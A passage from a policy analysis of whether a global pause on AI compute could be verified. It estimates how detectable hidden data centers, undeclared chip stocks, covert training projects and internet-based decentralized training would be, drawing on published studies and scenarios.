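| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Cooperation from utilities |
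| Intelligence and documents | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Varies |

The last row includes building permits, sales records, company documents and changes in where AI researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend rewards for whistleblowers.

The ratings are much worse when the owner is hiding the site. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records then work only partly at 100,000 H100e and fail at 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100e. They recommend combining methods, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If two independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, using both would raise the chance to 75%. The gain would be smaller against a careful owner, because one who hides a site from satellites will probably try to disguise its electricity use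 too.

The study's own summary on the forum LessWrong, *is a pause enforceable new paper out* (2026), is more optimistic than the table. It describes a pause as seemingly enforceable for as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100e, and mentions only briefly that concealment may raise that number. A reader quoted the study's warning in reply that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out with full confidence. The reader added that a pause on research alone would be harder to monitor, because companies could still legally run existing models.

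Buterin's version of the pause would mostly avoid the problem of working out what a cluster is doing. Nearly all large clusters would be off, so running one without an exemption would itself be a violation.

### Heat, power and construction

Cooling equipment is usually the best clue from outside, but it becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 MW. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but an owner would normally install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to handle that much power. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

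A 1 MW site, with about 1,000 H100e, is usually cooled by an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A container with 100 H100e needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

The evidence for a limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers, which identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. But the largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the limit could be anywhere from there to 10 MW, or about 3,000 to 10,000 H100e. Nobody was hiding these sites, either. A high detection rate also isn't enough for searching a whole country, because the classifier might flag thousands of ordinary factories. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies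 may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records, by contrast, turn up too many candidates. Data centers use nearly the same amount of power day and night, and a utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW, which was probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States alone.

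Inspectors could visit every site on a list of a few thousand. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, visiting all aluminum smelters to make sure none has become a data center. But a list of every site that draws at least 100 kW would include millions of ordinary businesses. Utilities also have no records of the electricity a site generates for itself.

Construction is visible for longer than most other signals. A large site needs transmission lines and a substation. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines serving smelters and desalination plants with similar power needs. If a site was already running when monitoring began, analysts could look through old images of it, much as Epoch did to date the buildings at Horinger.

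Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a rich state could put 100,000 H100e on the seabed, but only at great cost. They also conclude that outsiders would have a good chance of detecting the site during construction and maintenance, but would otherwise struggle to detect it once it was running. They consider hidden sites on land more likely.

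More efficient chips weaken all the signals that depend on power use. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold 16,000 in a year, about 26,000 in two years and more than 100,000 in five.

The trend is less worrying for a pause, because the pause's target is a share of the world's compute, and the world's stock is growing faster than chip efficiency. Today, 10 percent of the stock would fill 420 sites of 10,000 H100e each. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, 10 percent would fill about 870 sites of 16,000 H100e each. Anyone trying to hide a constant share would have to roughly double the number of sites each year, and each extra site would increase the chance of detection.

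### Why the estimates differ

Scher and colleagues rate finding a site as easy at 100,000 chips and quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten give similar ratings for sites that nobody is hiding. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. Scher worked on both the scale and the 5,000-chip estimate, so the difference probably isn't just a disagreement about what satellites can see.

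Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is searching and who is hiding. The scale comes from a discussion of governments that are honestly collecting the chips in their own territory and have the legal powers to do so. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that is itself breaking the agreement. Its clusters might use air-cooled chips and look much like other data centers from the outside, and a cluster of 5,000 chips would be smaller than those Clymer's classifier reliably found.

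They also assume that the state already has the chips. This matters because a check of the factories' records might show that 100,000 chips were missing even if a search for buildings failed.

The hardest cases to judge are sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that a government is concealing. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100e, while Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden site of 100,000. Neither view is based on a trial in which one team hid a data center and another looked for it, and Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the weak points of their study. When planning a pause, it seems prudent to assume that a capable state could hide some sites of 10,000 H100e for a year or two, but would take a large risk by trying to hide one of 100,000.

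According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a search for clusters that small would have to cover gaming hardware too.

### Could a million chips be missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten also approach the problem from the supply side. At the end of 2025, 4.5 million H100e had no named owner. They think investigators could probably trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for, and they treat that remainder as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

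The figure of one million H100e is more useful as a guess about the total stock than about any single site. A site that large would draw about a gigawatt, nearly as much as Amazon's New Carlisle site, and satellites could easily see it. The same stock could instead be spread across 100 sites of 10,000 H100e or 1,000 sites of 1,000.

The guess of a million is rough and could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten don't calculate how much of the 4.5 million investigators could trace. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to small companies and universities that would declare them if asked. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and a government could hide chips that a well-known company had bought on its behalf, so a determined state might be able to conceal more than a million. The guess is still of the same order of magnitude as the 660,000 H100e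 that smugglers are thought to have moved into China.

The figure of a million unaccounted H100e is also out of date. That was about 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the unaccounted share has stayed the same, it would amount to about 2.1 million H100e in September 2026.

| Undeclared compute still running | Share of the world's compute | Compared with what a 90% cut leaves | Compared with what a 99% cut leaves |
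|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e, end of 2025 | 5% | Half | 5 times as much |
| 1 million H100e, September 2026 | 2.4% | A quarter | 2.4 times as much |
| 2.1 million H100e, September 2026 | 5% | Half | 5 times as much |

If a million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running in secret in September 2026, a 99 percent cut in the world's AI compute would fail even if every declared chip stopped. A 90 percent cut could still succeed, but the owners of declared chips would have to stop about 92 percent of their compute to make up for the hidden chips. With 2.1 million hidden H100e, they would have to stop about 95 percent, which leaves little for exemptions. With 4.2 million, stopping every declared chip would only just be enough.

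These figures assume that all the hidden chips are running. Chips that sit in a warehouse throughout the pause don't count against the cut, although they could give their owner a head start afterward.

### Hiding from a government, and hiding by one

A company that hides chips from its own government could be exposed by tax inspectors, lenders, utilities, building authorities or its own staff. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100e cost about $310 million, which is hard to leave out of its accounts. A company might be able to hide a few hundred H100e for the length of a pause, but hiding 10,000 seems unlikely where the authorities are actively looking.

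A government that hides its own chips controls much of what foreign inspectors need to find them. It can close its airspace, withhold electricity records and issue false permits. The inspectors would still have satellites, some sales records from other countries, and people willing to talk.

Scher and colleagues rate search methods separately for domestic authorities and for foreign countries checking on them. Some of the ratings differ a good deal:

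| Method | Domestic authorities | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Very useful down to 100 H100e | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful down to 1,000 H100e | Very useful at all sizes down to 16 |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 H100e | Very useful from 10,000 H100e |
| Sting operations | Very useful for small clusters | Not used |

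Police can question any technician in the country, so they depend less on volunteer informants. Foreign inspectors might get only a few interviews, with people the host government had prepared, so an unexpected informant could be far more valuable to them. Sting operations abroad would violate the host country's sovereignty.

The rating for sales records may be too generous in the foreign case. It makes sense for imported chips, because the seller is outside the importing country's control, but the records for chips that China makes itself would come from the government under suspicion.

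Large clusters also need many people to keep them running. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, as Teague and colleagues note. A hidden cluster doing similar work would need technicians who knew what they were repairing, along with guards, electricians and managers.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of sites. If each site has a chance *p* of exposure by an informant in a year, and there are *k* sites, then:

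*chance that informants expose at least one site in two years = 1 − (1 − p)^(2k)*

Suppose each hidden site has only a 2 percent chance of being exposed by a leak each year. A government with a million H100e in 100 sites of 10,000 would have about a 98 percent chance of having at least one site exposed during a two-year pause. With ten sites of 100,000, the chance would be 33 percent, but each site would be much easier to see from above. The 2 percent is invented, and a very repressive state might keep the rate lower. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, which isn't really true, since one frightened official could know about all the sites or none.

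Exposing one site would show that the government was cheating and justify a wider search, even though it wouldn't reveal the other 99. Scher and colleagues would allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a suspicious place in another. Other governments would probably treat a refusal as a warning, though it wouldn't prove that chips were there.

### Stockpiling before the announcement

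The best time to build a hidden stock is before anyone requires a declaration. Buying chips without disclosing them is legal in most places, and there would be no earlier register entry to check the owner's later declaration against. Almost every method in the first table would also fail to detect chips in storage, because they use no power and give off no heat. Roughly 9 million H100e have been delivered but are not yet running, so a hidden stock of 1 million H100e wouldn't look unusual.

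However, the owner would need sites with power and cooling to use the chips during a pause. A government could build these in advance, but without knowing when the pause would come, and its stock would quickly shrink as a share of the world's compute. A million H100e hidden in September 2026 would be less than 1 percent of the total after about nine months at the current growth rate, and about 0.2 percent after two years. To maintain its share, the government would have to keep diverting new chips every year, which would leave more evidence in the sales records. An old stockpile could still be dangerous if better algorithms made it more useful, but it would hardly affect whether the world reached a 90 percent cut.

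Diverting chips after the announcement would be harder, at least if a register already existed. The register would list each chip's serial number and address, and inspectors would notice a missing chip at the next count. A million H100e is about 5,600 of Nvidia's newer racks, assuming each of the 72 chips in a rack is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Someone would have to move those racks out of buildings inspectors were already watching and into others with a combined gigawatt of unused power.

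The riskiest period is probably between the first serious talk of a pause and the first complete count. Owners would have a strong reason to hide chips, and officials couldn't yet prove that any were missing. Smaller owners would have the most time to hide them, since MIRI's timetable starts with the largest clusters. Negotiations could add months or years before that timetable begins.

Scher and colleagues want governments to start locating data centers, tracking chips, and mapping smuggling routes now, well before an agreement, and to avoid building secret data centers of their own. Intelligence gathered before the agreement would give each side an independent estimate to compare with the other's declaration.

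## How much undeclared compute would be enough to continue frontier training?

About 13,000 H100e could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 within a two-year pause. A capable state could plausibly hide that many at two sites. But one run isn't enough to keep improving AI, because developers use far more compute for experiments than for any one model's final training run. A hidden project would need something like 1.2 million H100e to complete even one year of a leading developer's 2026 research within the same two years. Better algorithms, stolen models or AI researchers could lower that number, though nobody knows by how much.

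### How long one run takes

The length of a training run depends on its size and on how much useful work the chips do:

*training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)*

Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and the whole run can stop when one of them breaks. At 30 percent utilization, one H100e with a peak speed of 2×10^15 operations per second gets through 6×10^14 useful ones. (At 40 percent, every time in the table would be a quarter shorter.)

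Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a 2025 training run is 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 96 days on 100,000 H100e. The table also shows how long a run ten times larger would take.

| Chips (H100e) | Run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Run of 5×10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 years | 264 years |
| 10,000 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 420,000 | 23 days | 230 days |
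| 1,000,000 | 10 days | 96 days |

The larger run is a guess at where the frontier is now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about a year and a half. But Epoch has little data after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights.

A hidden project would need about 26,000 H100e to finish the smaller run in a one-year pause, or 13,000 in a two-year pause. The larger run would need 264,000 or 132,000, respectively. A single site of 10,000 H100e would complete only three-quarters of the smaller run in two years, but two such sites working together could finish it in 16 months. Fourteen sites would need almost the full two years to finish the larger run. These estimates assume that separate sites can share a run without losing speed, which is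 doubtful.

These times are probably too short for another reason. The peak speed is for 8-bit numbers, and parts of the training may need 16-bit numbers, which are slower to process. If this reduced utilization to 20 percent, training would take 50 percent longer.

Even so, a single run takes a tiny share of the world's chips. A 99 percent cut would have left the 420,000 H100e in the table running in September 2026. One developer with all of them could complete the larger run in under eight months. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Those chips could complete the same run in 146 days, or in 11 months if the true number is 290,000, the bottom of the estimate. But the smuggled chips belong to many owners, and a government would have to gather them or link them up first.

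### The research around a run

A developer uses a lot of compute before the final training run. Its researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training method in smaller runs, and many of the changes don't help. They also use existing models to write new training material. Reinforcement learning uses additional compute because the model has to attempt each task many times.

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would have taken about 3 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the company's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the total grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, and the run would occupy 26,400 of them for a year. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity point to another fourfold increase in compute during 2026. A run ten times larger would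 then take about 7 percent of the year's compute.

OpenAI uses some of the rest to serve its customers. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. If OpenAI's split were similar, one large run would be between 5 and 11 percent of its research compute. This figure is rough, because the disclosure is only an illustration and a company might do several large runs in a year. The share of other work may also be growing. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, an earlier scenario by AI Futures Project, expected developers to shift their compute toward automated research and data generation.

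A hidden project would have no customers, so it could use all its compute for research. Based on the 64 percent figure, the next table shows how long it would need to match the compute OpenAI uses for capabilities research in a year.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | OpenAI's research in 2025 | OpenAI's research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 years | Over 200 years |
| 100,000 | 5.8 years | 24 years |
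| 1,000,000 | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 2,100,000 | 3 months | 1.1 years |

The gap between 100,000 and a million H100e matters most. With 100,000, a project could repeat the 2025 run in about three months but would need almost six years for the accompanying research. With a million, it would be a serious developer by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used a total of 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had a little over a million. xAI's total is about the same as the median estimate for smuggled chips.

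A hidden stock of a million chips would still fall behind if developers operating openly kept adding compute at their usual rate, but they would not be doing so during a pause.

### AI Futures Project's covert project

For *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, AI Futures Project analyzed how the United States or China might divert chips to a hidden program before their Plan A deal takes effect. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming the United States also carries out its part competently. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance of detection.

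In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has less than that, about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half is used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25% of all compute, and about 0.5% as much as the open projects use for research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and contributed some text to the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent. That is slightly above the top of the interval and six times the share in the branch, so it isn't clear what size of project the estimate of a decade applies to.

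The claim that a covert project would progress slowly depends mostly on the assumption that compute limits research. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project said that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of compute. If so, researchers at a covert project would have plenty of ideas but wait a long time to test each one.

The other main assumption is that few new algorithms reach the covert project from outside. To limit such leaks, Plan A lets AI improve mainly through more compute and tries to slow work on algorithms. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, which a covert project could read. AI Futures Project replies that companies will invest less in better algorithms if they have to give them away. According to a commenter who quoted him from a podcast, Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted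 that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter thought regulators couldn't slow algorithms by more than a factor of two, since officials would struggle to tell a dangerous advance from an ordinary product improvement. That objection seems fair, and if it is right, the covert project would move faster than AI Futures Project expects.

Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo's view as "a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones." The transparent projects keep improving for most of the decade under Plan A, but they would stop under Buterin's proposed compute pause, so even a slow covert project would gain on them every month.

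Kokotajlo accepts a version of this point. In reply to a reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry, he wrote that 100,000 hidden GPUs wouldn't give a country much of an advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one in a world without other advanced chips. He imagined a project using those GPUs making its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, which would leave it a few years from fully automating AI research, though he said it wasn't obvious how things would go.

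In Kokotajlo's example, the covert project becomes ten to a hundred times as efficient in ten years, which is a gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain for the field as a whole. At these rates, the project would become 1.6 to 2.5 times as efficient during a two-year pause, a gain the whole field would make in about five to ten months. So a project of that size would probably get somewhat ahead, but not far ahead. However, Kokotajlo's numbers were part of a thought experiment, and progress might be faster in the early years than in the later ones.

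A million hidden H100e would have been 2.4 percent of the world's compute in September 2026, almost ten times the covert project's share in the 2029 branch. The scenario's result therefore doesn't automatically apply to a pause that starts in the next year or so.

### Matching the old frontier and passing it

A developer that already has a frontier model could match the pre-pause frontier without any more training. A pause would turn off its chips but not erase the model's weights, and a modest number of hidden chips could run copies of the model. Only a newcomer would have to train such a model from scratch, and it might steal one instead.

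Theft of AI technology is a realistic possibility. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China's reasons to steal it from the United States used to be limited but are growing, because the best models now give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic hadn't released its Mythos model for outsiders to try, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. Lohn lists model weights, algorithms and practical training know-how as possible targets. The know-how could be very useful to a project with few chips, because the project wouldn't have to repeat the experiments from which the original developer learned what doesn't work.

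Even without theft, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a newcomer could match a model from the 5×10^26 FLOP run with about 6×10^25 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100e could do that in about 107 days, compared with 2.6 years at the start. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since most researchers would have few chips to test their ideas on.

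To pass the old frontier, a project has to find something that works better than what the leading developers had already tried. Stolen weights would shorten this too, because the project could start with a finished model and give it more reinforcement learning. Suppose that a useful round of reinforcement learning takes a tenth of the computation of the larger run (a fraction invented for illustration), or 5×10^26 FLOP. A round would then take 96 days on 100,000 H100e, leaving time for several in a two-year pause. On 10,000 H100e, even one round would take longer than the pause. The project would also have to find tasks that taught the model something new.

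The most worrying possibility is a much more efficient algorithm. One reader argued, in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, that researchers would probably discover how to make a superhuman AI that runs on modest hardware, so limits on giant clusters can't prevent disaster by themselves. If a new method needed a hundredth of the computation, then by the formula 1,000 H100e could do the equivalent of the 2025 run in 96 days, and a cluster that size could be below the register's threshold.

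The human brain is some evidence that such methods are possible. A common but very uncertain guess is that it performs about 10^15 operations per second. If so, a single H100 already has more raw speed, but nobody knows how to use the chip that well. Another reader in the same discussion claimed, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning the improvements come from large experiments or help mainly in large models. If that number is even roughly right, a small hidden project would have trouble finding the better methods, although it could still copy ones that others had found.

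AIs that do research might help a small project choose better experiments, but running many of them would take a lot of compute. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6 percent of its compute. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2026 and 2027, 6 percent of it would be about 1.6 million H100e, more than most estimates of what anyone could hide. A project with 100,000 H100e could run perhaps 60,000 copies, but that would leave no chips for the experiments the copies proposed.

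This trade-off would matter less if the AI researchers were good enough to need few experiments. AI Futures Project starts its deal about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal comes after that point. A hidden stock of compute that would be too small in 2026 might be enough a few years later, because the project would begin with far more capable AI.

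A hidden project's chips would wear out, but probably too slowly to matter. A reader of the scenario thought most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a covert project that had to last until 2040. But in a two-year pause, a project that lost a fifth of its original chips each year and couldn't replace them would still complete 80 percent of its planned computing.

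## Could consumer graphics cards and mining fleets replace the idled compute?

Home computers would probably replace less than 1 percent of the idled compute. The world's gaming cards have a theoretical capacity of roughly 10 to 20 million H100e, a quarter to a half that of all AI chips. If their owners devoted them to AI, even a 90 percent cut in AI compute would be impossible. But the largest volunteer computing project so far peaked at the equivalent of about 1,200 H100e, and the largest training runs over the internet used data-center chips. A network of small clusters of AI chips, each below the registration threshold, is a more serious problem.

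### The stock on paper

Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* puts shipments of desktop graphics cards at 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts 193 million cards in use in 2030. His firm's forecasts change a lot. Its forecast for 2029 rose from 152 million, as reported in GfxSpeak's *JPR* (2025), to 183 million two quarters later in Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*. A round guess for the number in use today is 200 million, not counting laptops and game consoles. The world's stock of 42 million H100e excludes these cards because Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its count of Nvidia's chips.

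The popular RTX 5070 is about a tenth as fast as an H100. Many cards in use are older and slower, so the average is probably closer to a twentieth.

Ethereum miners also used graphics cards until September 2022, when the blockchain stopped relying on mining. Many sold their cards to gamers, so some of those cards are already included in the 200 million. Most office and university computers have no separate graphics card, and even a very large number of them would add little. The table's figures for mining cards and for office and university computers are assumptions, not counts.

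| Hardware | Number | H100e each | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 200 million | 0.05 to 0.1 | 10 to 20 |
| Former Ethereum cards | 10 million | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Idle office and university computers | 300 million | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| Bitcoin machines | Millions | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **About 11 to 21** |

Bitcoin machines count for nothing because their chips can only calculate one cryptographic function and can't train a model.

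Mining sites could still host AI chips because they already have power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the mining network's speed at about 943 million trillion calculations per second. If every machine were as efficient as a modern fleet, the network would draw about 14 GW, nearly as much as the 99 data centers on Epoch's list combined. That could power about 15 million H100e at the compute per watt of today's largest AI data centers.

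A mining site has power, but it can't train AI until someone installs AI chips in it. Some mining companies, such as IREN, have been doing this, and their converted sites belong in the register like any other data center. In a pause, the remaining mining sites would mainly matter to someone who had undeclared chips and needed somewhere to run them, which is a good reason for inspectors to visit those sites.

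### Why most of it would stay on paper

The first obstacle is memory. An RTX 5070 has 12 GB. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters (or weights), takes up 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, so just holding it would require 56 cards. Training needs more memory, because the cards must also store the proposed changes to the parameters and running averages of earlier changes. At a common 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model would need about 900 cards.

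The card also uses more electricity than the largest data centers do for the same compute. It draws about 250 watts at full load, so the ten cards needed to match one H100e draw 2.5 kW, while those data centers use about 0.9 kW of IT power per H100e. Running one card day and night for a year would cost its owner about $330 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The owners also have to want to take part. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing network to date, and at its peak it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Epoch AI puts that peak at 2.43×10^18 operations per second, or about 1,200 H100e, though the comparison is rough because protein simulations need higher numerical precision than AI does. Even a hundred such networks would provide only about 0.3 percent of the world's AI compute.

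Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI notes that this is on the scale of the compute used to train GPT-4 and other models of an earlier generation. It is only 4 percent of one of the largest runs of 2025. The calculation also assumes that the whole network does useful training work the whole time, but home computers go to sleep, lose their connections and get switched back to games.

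### Sending one update over a home connection

In ordinary training across several machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every batch of data, the machines combine the changes they propose, so that all the copies stay the same. Each exchange takes roughly:

*exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed*

The factor of 2 is there because each machine has to both send and receive. Epoch AI applies this formula to a model with 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take a little over eight days. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole training run would take more than 5,000 years.

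The same exchange takes less than half an hour over a link of 25 gigabits per second. Data centers use many faster links at once, so the exchange takes much less time there. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* describes internet connections as roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center. Pluralis, which trains models over the internet, argues that this gap is not a fundamental barrier.

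### Synchronizing less often

The main way around the problem is to communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it contacts the others. The machines then average the changes they have made since the last exchange, and each continues from the updated model. In the researchers' tests, machines could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

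The copies drift apart while they train alone, so the average of their changes is worse than what they would have learned together. More machines make this worse. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so that a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then for *n* machines:

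*extra computation factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)*

With 10,000 machines the factor is 6. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like that size.

Machines can also send less each time. SparseLoCo, a later method, divides the proposed changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The message is about 146 times smaller than if the machine sent every number in the block at the usual 32 bits. The machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so the information isn't all lost.

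If machines exchange such messages once every 30 steps, the traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400, and the time needed on a home connection drops from 5,000 years to a little over one year. So bandwidth alone doesn't rule out very large runs over the internet, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion.

However, this calculation assumes that every home can store the whole model. Otherwise volunteers have to split each copy between them, and each machine must pass its results to the next many times in every step. This traffic is less of a bottleneck for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Developers have also found ways to compress these intermediate results up to 100-fold. But if a machine drops out, the machines waiting for its results must stop unless another machine has a spare copy of its part of the model.

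13,000 H100e could repeat one of the largest runs of 2025 in two years. With a sixfold loss, the network would need 78,000 H100e, or 780,000 RTX 5070s running around the clock. If the average volunteer's computer is on half the time, the run would need about 1.6 million volunteers for two years, before any losses from splitting the model. Their computers would provide more than 60 times as much computing power as Folding@home at its peak. The resulting model would be about as good as those of 2025. Matching one year of a leading developer's 2026 research in two years would take at least 12 million RTX 5070s running constantly.

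### The largest runs so far

A training run's total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. By this estimate, Covenant-72B used the most FLOP of the runs over the internet in the table below, although Orion-100B has more parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s |
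| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 5×10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7×10^20 | 48 A100s |

The machines that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 worked independently for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes synchronizing. Its successor, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning on an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning works better over the internet because most machines only have to download the model, attempt tasks and send back the results, and they can use a slightly outdated version of the model. The machines that attempted tasks used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But Prime Intellect ran its larger INTELLECT-3 project in a conventional centralized setting.

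*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone could join without permission. A blockchain recorded the contributions and paid for useful ones, and software checked whether each participant's changes improved the model. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Whenever some left, others replaced them, but participation was still low enough that the developers had to extend the training schedule.

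The participants worked for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronized in 70 seconds, even though the developers assumed upload speeds of only 110 megabits per second. A compressed update for a model this size would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed, so the limit may apply to each chip and not to each participant. An ordinary home connection would have been slower.

On standard tests, the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, though it was trained on only about half as much text. It did better on a broad test of knowledge and slightly worse on some tests of common sense. *ImportAI 449* (2026) similarly describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

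Each participant used eight B200s, which are datacenter chips rather than gaming cards. Together these are equivalent to about 20 H100e, so each participant would have been over MIRI's registration line of 16 H100e. Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour at mid-2026 prices, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. At that rate, the whole run would have cost around $1.7 million, assuming the roughly 81 days of training implied by the number of tokens per round.

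Orion-100B, which Cruz presents as the largest training run over the open internet, is the largest only by number of parameters. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B. It did show that 16 separate chips could share one very large model, at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in the same place. All 48 chips in the run were in five American data centers, with upload speeds around 14 times those of a typical home. Macrocosmos plans to add consumer cards later.

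Growth hasn't been steady, either. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came from a competition on the same part of the blockchain that hosted Covenant-72B, but it is only a seventh of Covenant-72B's size.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. The gap in speed may have been even larger. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9×10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data center. But the length of the finished run implies an average closer to 7×10^16, which is more than 4,000 times fewer.

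Training runs over the internet have grown in size about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because someone would have to contribute an enormous amount of hardware. From comparisons with Folding@home and the money invested in Bitcoin mining, it estimates that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth could continue at its current rate for three to six years. The three-to-six-year estimate seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

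A pause should help the volunteers by halting progress at the frontier, but it would also take away most of their hardware. Their largest runs relied on A100s, H100s and B200s, mostly the kind of chip that people rent by the hour from cloud companies, and those companies would be switching their chips off. Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment shows that a decentralized network can attract that much money, but during a pause there might be few AI chips to buy with it.

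### Many small clusters of AI chips

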